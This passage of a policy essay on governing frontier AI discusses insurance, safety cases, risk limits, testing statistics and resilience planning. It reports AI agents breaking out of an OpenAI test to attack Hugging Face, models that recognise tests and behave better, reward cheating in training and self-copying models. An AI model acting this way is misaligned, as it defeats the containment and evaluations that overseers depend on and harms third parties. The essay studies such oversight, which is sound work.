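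Insurers worry most about many customers suffering the same failure at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said that the industry could absorb a single loss of $400 million, but not 10,000 related claims caused by one AI provider's error. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, like the house fires in the earlier example, the insurer pays roughly $10 million every year. If the businesses all use the same model and all lose the money at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in one year out of a thousand. The average yearly payout is the same, but the insurer now needs $10 billion in reserve.

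Anthropic warned in its stock market filing that a catastrophe might be more than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

### Does the lack of insurance mark the limit?

Beck treated the lack of private insurance as a sign that a danger had grown beyond what industrial society could manage. Anthropic's filing supports his view for the largest losses, since no insurer could pay $10 trillion.

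The nuclear industry, one of Beck's main examples, gives his argument less support. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that insurers have successfully priced the nuclear risk they bear, although policy limits protect them from catastrophic losses. They could do so because Congress had separated the insurable part of the risk from the rest. Ordinary American property and liability policies all exclude nuclear accidents, but the plants have their own insurance and are closely supervised. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that catastrophic AI risks may need similar arrangements, including a mutual insurer owned by developers, special liability rules and government support.

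Insurers also exclude many AI losses that are manageable. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google over an AI-generated search summary that falsely said the company was being sued. Companies can correct false statements and courts can value the harm, but insurers may hesitate to cover such claims because they are new and the policy wording is unclear. Hacking insurance went through a similar period of exclusions before specialised policies appeared.

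The lack of insurance is therefore better evidence of who would be left to pay than of whether people can control a danger. OpenAI's later experiments suggest that its ordinary product safeguards would have made the Hugging Face break-in far less likely, and the company could have switched them on without consulting an insurer.

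## Safety cases and numerical risk limits, as used in other hazardous industries

To get permission to run a nuclear reactor in Britain, an operator must convince a government regulator that its plant is safe enough. It does this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Researchers described what a safety case for frontier AI might look like in 2024, and OpenAI adopted the idea for its own training runs in 2026.

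### How a safety case works

A safety case starts with a claim about an outcome, such as that a loss of cooling water at a certain reactor will release dangerous radiation less than once in a million years. The operator breaks this into smaller claims: the main pumps rarely fail, the backup pumps start if the main pumps fail, and the containment building holds if both fail. The operator supports each claim with evidence, such as maintenance records and test results, and states the conditions on which the argument depends. If the operator later raises the reactor's power or fits a different kind of pump, the old argument is no longer valid and the operator has to make a new one.

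*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as "structured, defensible arguments". They must be defensible because a reviewer will challenge them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the operator shows otherwise.

Safety inspectors in industries such as energy and transport used to check whether a design followed specific rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could follow every rule without examining its system as a whole. After one of these accidents, the 1988 fire on the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha, killed 167 people, Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore installations.

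### The British nuclear model

British nuclear operators must show, in safety cases submitted to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), that they have reduced risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The idea comes from a 1949 court judgment about a miner's death, which held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

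Suppose new filters would reduce the expected harm from a plant by £1 million a year. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify spending up to £1 million a year on them, but under ALARP the operator must be willing to spend more. The law sets no fixed multiple, but the operator would struggle to justify refusing at a price of £2 million and could probably justify it at £50 million. In a criminal prosecution, the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires the operator to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

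British regulators have also published figures for the risks they will tolerate. The first two rows below come from the Health and Safety Executive's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), and the third from ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles* (2014).

| Risk, per year | Upper figure | Lower figure |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker in a hazardous job | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Death of a member of the public exposed to the hazard | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
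| Accident at a nuclear site that kills 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

For comparison, road accidents kill about 1 in 40,000 people in Britain each year. Regulators normally do not tolerate a risk to an individual above the upper figure, whatever its benefits. They rarely ask for further improvements when the risk is below the lower figure. If the risk is between the two, the operator may carry on if it has met the ALARP duty. ONR uses the figures for large accidents as targets to guide its inspectors, not as legal limits.

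The British system therefore puts the burden of proof on the operator without banning the activity. Unlike the Wingspread Statement, it also sets a standard for meeting that burden, so an operator knows roughly what it must show to be allowed to build and run a reactor.

Safety cases can also give false assurance. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found the document full of errors, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

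### A safety case for an AI model

Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case for a typical frontier model, based on the argument that the model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe (an "inability argument"). The table applies their sketch to the model in the epidemic example, as it was before the software firm adapted it.

| Part of the case | What the developer argues | Evidence |
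|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Selling access to the model carries less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people | The three claims below |
| Claim 1 | The developer has found every serious way this could happen, including an engineered epidemic | A survey of possible dangers, checked by outsiders |
| Claim 2 (**the weakest step**) | If a model can't guide an amateur through certain laboratory steps, the risk of an epidemic stays within the limit | The judgement of experts |
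| Claim 3 | This model can't guide an amateur through those steps | Test results, and reports from outsiders who tried to draw out its abilities |
| Conditions | The case lapses if the model improves by more than a year's expected progress in prompting and tools, or if further training uses over 10 per cent of the original computing power | Records of training and use |

Claim 2 is the weakest because the experts have to turn an observation about ability into a probability of disaster. Suppose 100 people a year seriously try to start an epidemic with the model's help. To stay within the limit, each one's chance of success must be below about 1 in a billion. If 150 amateurs attempted the laboratory work in a trial and all failed, the result would show only that an amateur's chance is below 2 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The experts would have to estimate the remaining 20-million-fold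 reduction in risk without data from the trial. Some of that reduction is easy to justify, since a criminal must also buy materials, avoid the police and spread the disease, but no one has measured how much these obstacles reduce the risk.

If the software firm weakened the model's safeguards, it would be using the model in a way the original safety case did not cover. Under the conditions, someone would have to make a new case before the firm sold the research assistant. A firm could ignore this rule, but it could then no longer rely on the developer's assurances.

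Buhl and colleagues presented the sketch as an illustration and did not claim it would be good enough even for 2024 models. Inability arguments also fail once a model has the dangerous ability, as GPT-6 Astra does in hacking. The developer must then argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to establish either reliably for much more capable systems.

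Anthropic has tried to make a safety case about a model's behaviour. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Sam Bowman describes how his team listed nine ways a misaligned model might cause serious harm and wrote a couple of pages on each, explaining why the evidence suggested a low risk. They ended up defending a few dozen small claims instead of three big ones. This makes it easier for a critic to find the claim that fails, but harder to estimate the total remaining risk.

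### Limits on risk, and what other industries do

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, while a numerical risk limit sets the highest acceptable probability of a given harm, whatever causes it. A model that crosses a capability threshold may still be within the risk limit if its safeguards are very good, and one that crosses no threshold could exceed the limit because a billion people use it or because it controls a power grid. Claim 2 in the table is meant to connect the threshold to the limit.

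Other industries rely more on limits set by governments. Behrens and Özcan compared AI with nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a report for the think tank International Center for Future Generations. In all four industries, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, weighing it against the benefits. Companies must show that they meet the standard, and public or independent inspectors check them at the start and repeatedly afterwards. In AI, they found mostly voluntary promises, with loosely defined dangers and responses.

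Nuclear limits vary between countries. Behrens and Özcan give the American limits as a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of serious damage to a reactor's core and a 1 in a million chance of a large release of radiation. They call these figures requirements, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission mostly uses them as benchmarks. With 95 reactors each at the core damage limit, the United States would average one damaged core about every 105 years. The French limit for core damage is ten times stricter, while British regulators rely more on ALARP.

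These figures are engineers' calculations, and the actual accident rate has been higher. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima wrecked five reactor cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or about one every 4,000 reactor-years. Most of those reactors were old designs, so the comparison is unfair to newer ones. But the Fukushima plant failed because a tsunami was higher than its designers had allowed for, and a calculation can't include a cause that nobody took seriously. AI developers have the same problem and less experience to learn from.

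Behrens and Özcan also note that governments often introduced limits only after a disaster. The United States passed its law on the safety of federal dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam collapsed. They want AI regulators to borrow from other industries before a similar disaster happens.

It is unclear how far these methods would carry over to frontier AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford-led review, identifies unsolved problems at every stage, from planning to reducing the risk. They include how to estimate the severity and likelihood of harm, how to decide which risks are acceptable, and how to use the answers to decide about release. The review attributes the problems to disagreement among scientists, established methods that do not fit frontier AI, or developers' failure to follow agreed practices.

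Established safety standards start from a product's intended use, such as what a pump is for. A general-purpose model isn't limited to a particular use, and most AI standards predate these models. Ziosi and colleagues deliberately propose no solutions, and they warn that an area with few listed problems may just be one that researchers have hardly explored.

When nobody can calculate a convincing probability, the ALARP duty may be more useful than a numerical limit. The Hugging Face break-in shows how it could work. Even without knowing the chance of a break-in, an inspector could have asked in June why OpenAI had left off its usual product safeguards. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, but it would have had to show that it could not do so behind stronger barriers or with its monitors running. The duty still requires a rough idea of the danger, so that the burden of a precaution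 can be weighed against it. But a rough idea is often enough to show that an easy precaution is worth taking.

### Three million clean trials

Some developers may hope to prove a model safe by testing it many times. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of tasks, independently each time. Its chance of completing *n* tasks without misbehaving is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set this chance at 5 per cent and solve for *p* to find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that rate is close to 3/*n*.

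After 300 trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the model fails less than 1 per cent of the time. Showing a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester would need about 4.7 million trials with no second failure. Even at a failure rate of one in a million, a model given a billion tasks a year would fail about 1,000 times a year.

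AI developers can run far more trials than reactor engineers can. If each task took eight hours and 10,000 agents worked at once, 3 million trials would take 100 days. OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents running in its July hacking test, so running that many trials is feasible. Making the trials independent and similar to real use is harder. A tester who runs 3 million variations on a few hundred tasks learns little about other tasks.

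Other industries avoid needing so many trials by combining several barriers. Suppose 3,000 clean trials show that a sandbox fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, and another 3,000 show the same for a monitor. If the two fail independently, both will fail together less than once in a million attempts, and showing this takes 6,000 trials instead of 3 million. But if one in ten of the agents that escape the sandbox can also fool the monitor, the figure rises to 1 in 10,000. Independence is a much riskier assumption for AI than for machinery because an AI agent might look for weaknesses in the backup system. Even for ordinary machinery, ONR generally rejects claims that a set of similar backup systems will all fail together less than once in 100,000 times they are needed, and it expects more modest claims for complex or new systems.

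Aviation authorities want a catastrophic failure in an airliner's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight. Manufacturers instead estimate the risk by combining the measured failure rates of individual parts. Software has no parts that wear out at a known rate, so the authorities set standards for how carefully engineers must write and check the code, rather than asking for a probability. AI developers cannot fully copy that approach, because nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line.

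The inference is weaker still if a model can detect that it is being tested. Suppose it detects a share *a* of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other *n*(1 − *a*) trials provide evidence about how it behaves when it does not detect a test, so the bound becomes 3/(*n*(1 − *a*)). If the model detects 99 per cent of 3 million tests, only 30,000 trials count, and the bound is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in a million. If it detects all of them, the tests provide no evidence about its failure rate in real use, however many the developer runs.

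Testers do not know *a*. They can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. When Anthropic suppressed internal signs of this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests, which suggests that ordinary tests had made its behaviour look better than it was. OpenAI's *Safety Systems*, a list of the company's research, includes a comparison of how agents behave in safety tests and in real use.

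Monitoring real use can avoid the problem, because the conditions match by definition. It works only if the monitors catch the failures, and the evidence arrives after people have started using the model. A developer can limit the danger by starting with a small group of users, as OpenAI did with Astra's hacking abilities, but it then collects evidence more slowly.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

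On 28 September 2026, during its pause in training, OpenAI proposed using safety cases before the riskiest part of training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, and that this would ideally amount to a full safety case. The company called a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and admitted that such cases would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

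The timing is a significant change from the 2024 proposal, whose main example was a decision to release a model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a safety case written only before release would not have covered them. However, the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and not later use inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

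OpenAI wants each case to cover three kinds of protection:

- **Alignment:** Developers should find and repair training tasks that reward cheating. They should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, with set levels at which this blocks further progress.
- **Containment:** They should have models try to break out of their sandboxes, fix whatever gaps this reveals, and keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter.
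- **Monitoring:** If staff do not respond to a priority alert in time, the training run should pause automatically.

The automated graders that reward a model during training should not be given its written reasoning. If they were, the model might learn to write reasoning that scored well, and the reasoning would become less useful to the people monitoring it.

Under the guidelines, a safety case lapses if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security flaw. A plan to pause all the affected runs then takes effect at once, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report. Such a rule might have kept OpenAI from resuming its hacking tests in July.

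OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. By 18 November, it said it had introduced safety cases, and it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. thezvi, often a harsh critic of the company, wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the guidelines might not be enough but would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI fully carried them out.

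As The Indian Express and 卜 describe them, the guidelines contain no maximum probability of harm. On 30 November, OpenAI moved closer to a common standard by proposing that all developers show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Developers can calculate perplexity exactly, unlike the chance of a catastrophe, but it measures ability, not danger. The proposal therefore sets another capability threshold and puts the burden of proof on the developer.

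### Who would judge the case

In the process Buhl and colleagues envisage, the developer writes the safety case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. In Britain's nuclear industry, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) both reviews the case and decides.

At OpenAI, senior leaders decide whether a training run goes ahead. A colleague first writes a "dissent report" that criticizes the safety case and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to answer it. The case then goes to a group that includes a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. 卜 reports that each of them can veto the run. This is an improvement on the Preparedness Framework, under which the Safety Advisory Group can only advise the chief executive. It also makes it harder for one enthusiastic executive to push a run through. But everyone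 with a veto works for OpenAI, which loses money and time when a run is vetoed.

Outsiders have a smaller role. Auditors should get enough access to check the case, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can read it. The four organisations that began working inside OpenAI in November are meant to complement its safety cases, according to a company statement that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, has six people for four months to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These could be the main claims of a safety case, and it is valuable that outsiders will test them.

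The terms are restrictive, however. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can also request the removal of confidential evidence, though not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the resulting gaps affect its conclusions. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Internal messages matter because the warnings before the Hugging Face break-in reached people who did not recognise their importance,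 which a polished safety case would probably not show.

A public regulator would need expert staff as well as legal powers. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation has more than 600 staff for about 35 licensed sites, while the EU's AI Office had 40 people working on AI safety when it gained its powers. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice already send the office something like a safety case, but they choose the acceptable level of risk themselves.

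Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to thezvi. It could give developers a common format for safety cases and perhaps a common risk limit, but in the industries that Behrens and Özcan studied, a government usually sets the limit. OpenAI has also proposed international technical standards, which governments could choose to write into law. InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) notes that the company does not intend them as a system for licensing developers, approving models or requiring checks before release. Under such standards, a developer could fail to convince an outside reviewer and still go ahead, unless a government required the reviewer's approval.

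## Building resilience and the capacity to regulate later

Bans, licences and safety cases all restrict a developer until someone has determined whether its model is dangerous. Two pairs of authors would instead leave developers mostly alone while this is uncertain, and use the time to prepare everyone else. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who distrust estimates of extinction risk, want to strengthen potential targets of attack. The lawyers Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock want governments to learn enough to regulate well later.

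### Defending the targets

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI is a tool that people can keep under control and that will change the economy over decades. "Normal" here doesn't mean unimportant, since the essay counts electricity as normal too. Factories got little out of electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station, because owners had to redesign the buildings first.

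Slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to redesign a factory, so here the two rely on a different argument. A model often can't classify a request as harmful or harmless, because the harm depends on what the person does with the answer. Someone who wants a persuasive email may be selling shoes or stealing passwords, and a model strict enough to refuse the thief would also refuse the shoe seller. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training can stop the theft whether a person or a model wrote the email.

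They also think that controls on models become less effective over time. In their 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they estimate that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. AI has no bottleneck like enriched uranium, which nuclear inspectors can track. A government that wanted to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation would have to tighten its controls each time somebody caught up, and a single cheaper training method could defeat them. Controls may also leave everyone dependent on a few models with the same flaws, just as widespread dependence on Microsoft Windows let worms spread so widely in the 2000s.

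Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is computer security. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites. Defenders succeeded by paying people to report flaws, testing software automatically and repairing it faster, without restricting access to computers. Fuzzers, programs that feed software strange inputs until something breaks, have long found flaws at a scale no human can match. Anyone could download them, but defenders had deeper access to their own systems and so could use them better. Narayanan and Kapoor want to bring AI-assisted testing to schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which often can't defend themselves now.

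To defend against biological attacks, they would target the steps an attacker must take after getting a model's answer. Governments could require better screening of synthetic DNA orders, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI to find the gaps. In the epidemic example, the supplier would have to check its orders, which would also stop an amateur who had learned the method from a book.

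The Hugging Face break-in partly supports this view, since the safety filters on commercial models hindered the defenders. But it also counts against the 2025 essay, which held that AI's risks come mainly from deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor expected a badly behaved system to fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. OpenAI was still testing the research model behind most of the attack, so no one had yet given it even a minor job.

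### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock assume that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, may arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. They also assume that governments will end up overseeing it anyway, because it will have military uses, and will need years to become competent at this. They conclude that governments should start preparing now and put off heavy restrictions until they know more. They call this "radical optionality", radical because governments would spend almost without limit on preparation.

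Their measures fall into four groups:

- **Information:** Developers would report to the government, publish safety policies and eventually undergo audits. Any employee could safely report a serious danger, whereas SB 53 protects only staff who work on risk. Winter and Bullock think reporting costs very little. Under an abandoned Biden-era proposal, they estimate, about five companies would each have sent one email every few months.
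- **People:** Governments would hire more experts than today's rules require and keep a "reserve corps" from the private sector for emergencies. Congress would give CAISI, the federal testing body, a permanent legal basis and more money. Its British counterpart has roughly ten times the funding.
- **Security:** The government would set voluntary standards for protecting model weights, since it can't control the use of a model that another country has already stolen.
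- **Flexible law:** Agencies would be able to update definitions without a new statute. SB 1047 covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose base had apparently cost less than $6 million in its final training run. Congress would also wait to override state laws until it had federal ones to replace them.

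Winter and Bullock think strict precaution ignores the harm that regulation can do. They prefer to rely instead on the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run. They also object to anticipatory governance, arguing that governments are bad at prediction. For example, Congress passed a law on home taping in 1992, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. The government's hands-off treatment of the early internet looks better in hindsight. Rules are also hard to remove once people have organised their work around them.

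But this objection applies to only one version of anticipatory governance, writing detailed rules for a future that may not come. Guston defines anticipatory governance as a capacity to manage a technology while people still can, which does not depend on a correct forecast. Winter and Bullock's own plan includes three of the OECD's five elements: strategic intelligence, agile regulation and international cooperation. They also admit that "some degree of anticipation is necessary", since they themselves predict that transformative AI may come and will have military uses. Their plan is therefore anticipatory governance in Guston's sense, with one large omission. They say little about involving the public early and mostly rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies.

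In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) concedes that people who are confident that restrictions would do more good than harm will think the plan "does not go far enough", but he expects them to prefer it to the status quo. One reader commented that the harder problem was deciding when to use the option.

### What preparing is worth

If preparation costs 1 unit and has a 5 per cent chance of averting a loss of 100, its expected benefit is 0.05 × 100 = 5, or five times its cost. Winter and Bullock make a much stronger claim, that a 5 per cent chance of helping would justify the expense "a thousand times over". For this to be true, the loss averted would have to be 20,000 times the cost. A $1 billion programme would have to avert a loss of $20 trillion, which is conceivable for a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

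Both calculations assume the warning comes in time. Say a prepared government needs three months to act and an unprepared one needs three years.

| Time between warning and harm | Unprepared government | Prepared government | Loss averted by preparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than three years | Acts in time | Acts in time | 0 |
| Three months to three years | Acts too late | Acts in time | 100 |
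| Less than three months | Acts too late | Acts too late | 0 |

Preparation helps only if the warning falls in the middle row. If the chance of that is *q*, the expected benefit of preparing is 5*q*. The government spent 1 on preparation, so at 60 per cent the benefit is three times the cost, at 20 per cent it equals the cost, and at 10 per cent it is half the cost.

A restriction imposed today needs no warning. Suppose the notice would never exceed three years, so that an unprepared government would always act too late. If the restriction averts the same loss at a cost of *C*, its net value is 5 − *C*, compared with 5*q* − 1 for preparing (ignoring the small expected cost of restricting later). Restricting now is therefore better whenever *C* is less than 6 − 5*q*. That limit is 1 if a usable warning is certain (*q* = 1) and 5 if the chance of one is 20 per cent (*q* = 0.2). Any chance of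 longer notice would lower these limits, because even an unprepared government might then wait and still act in time. People who agree about the danger and the cost of regulation may still disagree about precaution because they expect different amounts of notice.

Winter and Bullock also accept that officials with new tools may look for reasons to use them. If preparing brought a 10 per cent chance of a needless restriction that caused a loss of 10, the value of preparing would fall by another 1.

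Winter and Bullock's own list adds to the delay by leaving out wider emergency powers. They did this deliberately, partly because they thought the Pentagon was already abusing such powers to punish Anthropic. That is a good reason for caution, but officials who discovered an urgent danger might still have to ask Congress, which passed only 27 laws in 2023, for the power to stop it. Winter and Bullock mention one remedy, writing if-then commitments into regulation, but someone would have to choose the trigger in advance, using the same poor evidence that made them want to wait.

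### Emergency planning in China

Emergency planners try to settle such choices before the emergency. China has begun to do this for AI. In February 2025 its new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September a national standards committee issued guidelines that sort generative AI incidents into ten categories and four severity levels.

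*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026; first circulated November 2025) suggests how to extend this to catastrophes. It combines the four phases that Chinese law prescribes for any emergency with the capability thresholds that Western developers use.

| Phase | Trigger | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | None; this work comes first | Developers set thresholds, plan safeguards for each one, and open a channel to the authorities |
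| Monitoring and early warning | A model nears a threshold, users make suspicious requests, or a model seems to be copying itself | Developers, regulators and outside evaluators test models; cloud companies watch their hardware |
| Response and rescue | An emergency has begun | Developers restrict the model and report to the authorities; cloud companies can cut off its computing power |
| Recovery and reconstruction | The emergency is under control | Developers investigate, revise their policies and rehearse for the next one |

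Much of this is still missing. Providers of public chatbots in China generally have to register their models and pass a security assessment before release, which California and the EU do not require. But the assessment covers 31 risks, mostly concerning content, discrimination, fair dealing and reliability. A 2024 draft of the assessment standard mentioned self-copying models, malware, and biological and chemical weapons. Zhang and colleagues want the government to add tests for such dangers and to make safety policies compulsory. Three Chinese companies promised to publish such policies at a summit in Seoul in 2024, but none had done so by the time of the paper.

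The proposal also doesn't say whether the state or the developer would set the thresholds, and how precautionary it is depends on that choice. Zhang and colleagues compare their main interest to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, and the thresholds help mainly with the first two phases. Once an emergency has begun, the plan depends largely on companies shutting down their own models. For the last phase, Zhang and colleagues recommend "blameless" investigations, which encourage people to be honest about their mistakes. Someone other than the investigators would then have to decide who pays, or the result would be close to what Beck criticized.

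### Plans for when prevention fails

Western developers' safety policies have a similar gap. Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that they specify fairly well when a company will hold back a model, but assume that prevention will work. One of his examples is a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems but can't improve itself. It is unclear how dangerous that would be, and existing policies don't specify who should do what.

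He proposes a public registry of response plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry would then compare the plans to find conflicts. For example, a cloud company might plan to cut off a runaway model once the developer confirms the problem, while the developer plans to confirm it once the cloud company has sent its records. Each plan is sensible on its own, but neither company would act because each would be waiting for the other. It is much better to discover this on paper than during an emergency.

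Part of Mengesha's evidence comes from experiments on climate cooperation, in which players must jointly contribute enough to avoid a catastrophe. When they don't know exactly how much is enough, contributions collapse, even though everyone would prefer to cooperate. With a registry, companies would know more about one another's intentions but still wouldn't know where the danger begins, so it would solve only half of the problem.

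Mengesha acknowledges that the registry could fail. Companies might file plans they can't or won't carry out, officials might mistake having plans on file for being ready, and interested parties might influence the choice of scenarios. He suggests making companies post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act as promised. This would discourage companies from breaking promises, but it would also encourage them to promise less, as penalties under SB 53 may do.

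OpenAI and Hugging Face spent several days investigating the break-in separately, and the Australian government waited at least ten weeks for notice of a different attack. Even a modest measure, such as an agreed rule about whom to call and how soon, would have shortened both delays without anyone having to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

### Who would pay for the defences

The defences Narayanan and Kapoor favour need money and laws from the same governments that have neglected them for years. They acknowledge much of this themselves. In their 2025 essay they note that governments have long spent too little on preventing pandemics, and in the 2026 follow-up they call the American record on resilience "underwhelming". Building the defences requires legislators to pass budgets, agencies to cooperate and thousands of local bodies to do their part, whereas a president can restrict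 one company with a letter. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the country should get better at ordinary policymaking, which is good advice but no reason to expect the defences to exist when a dangerous model arrives.

Mengesha attributes the neglect to incentives. A company or agency that invests in coping with failure bears the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit. Winter and Bullock's plan has the same problem, and an agency can also lose staff after hiring them. Another reader of Bullock's article pointed out that the Supreme Court had ruled on 29 June 2026 that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and thought this would make it very hard to build an expert staff there.

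In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), Brian Jackson of the research organisation RAND tries to give governments a selfish reason to invest in resilience. He expects "normal AI accidents", borrowing Charles Perrow's idea that some failures are inevitable in complex systems whose parts are tightly linked. If he is right, a country's success with AI depends on the benefits that remain after subtracting the losses from accidents. A country that adopts advanced AI late but handles accidents slightly better could therefore overtake the country that adopted it first.

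The strength of this incentive depends on how bad the accidents are. In a hypothetical example, AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, and the runner-up starts five years later but has accident costs 5 per cent lower.

| Winner's accident costs per year | Winner's net benefit per year | Runner-up's net benefit per year | Time the runner-up needs to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 2 | 6.9 | About 2 years |
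| 20 | 80 | 81 | 400 years |

Jackson's argument is therefore persuasive for a government that expects AI to do nearly as much harm as good, but a government that expects the accidents to be modest would still do better to come first.

### Harm that nobody can recover from

None of Jackson's four scenarios involves human extinction or global destruction, and his reasoning can't extend to either, because nobody would be left to benefit later. Mengesha likewise accepts that prevention remains the best investment against threats to human existence. Two of China's four phases take place after an emergency has begun, and the last depends on somebody being able to rebuild.

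This is less of a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor than it may seem, because much of what they call resilience is prevention at a later stage. Screening DNA orders works equally well whether the epidemic it stops would have killed a thousand people or a billion. But screening blocks a known route, and an AI system much more capable than its operators might find another.

They call that danger "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. But studying AI can add to the danger in a way that observing an asteroid cannot, because developers learn about very capable systems partly by building them. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during a test.

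Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some of their measures could make a superintelligent system harder to control, including releasing open models, promoting competition between developers and dividing authority among several regulators. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course. A government can merge two regulators again, but changing course later doesn't work for open models, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

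Radical optionality has a similar limit. The right to decide later is valuable if smaller incidents come first, as they did in 2026, but useless if the first clear evidence of danger is the catastrophe itself.

### How much notice 2026 gave

Those incidents left little time to respond. OpenAI staff saw agents cooperating and reaching the internet in late May, and the attack on Hugging Face began about six weeks later, on 11 July. The agents involved went from exchanging messages to breaking in within a few days. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra four weeks after concluding that it might be critically dangerous. With six weeks' notice, a government could have asked questions and perhaps stopped a test, but only if it already had expert staff and legal powers. Only OpenAI had that notice, which supports Winter and Bullock's decision to put reporting first.

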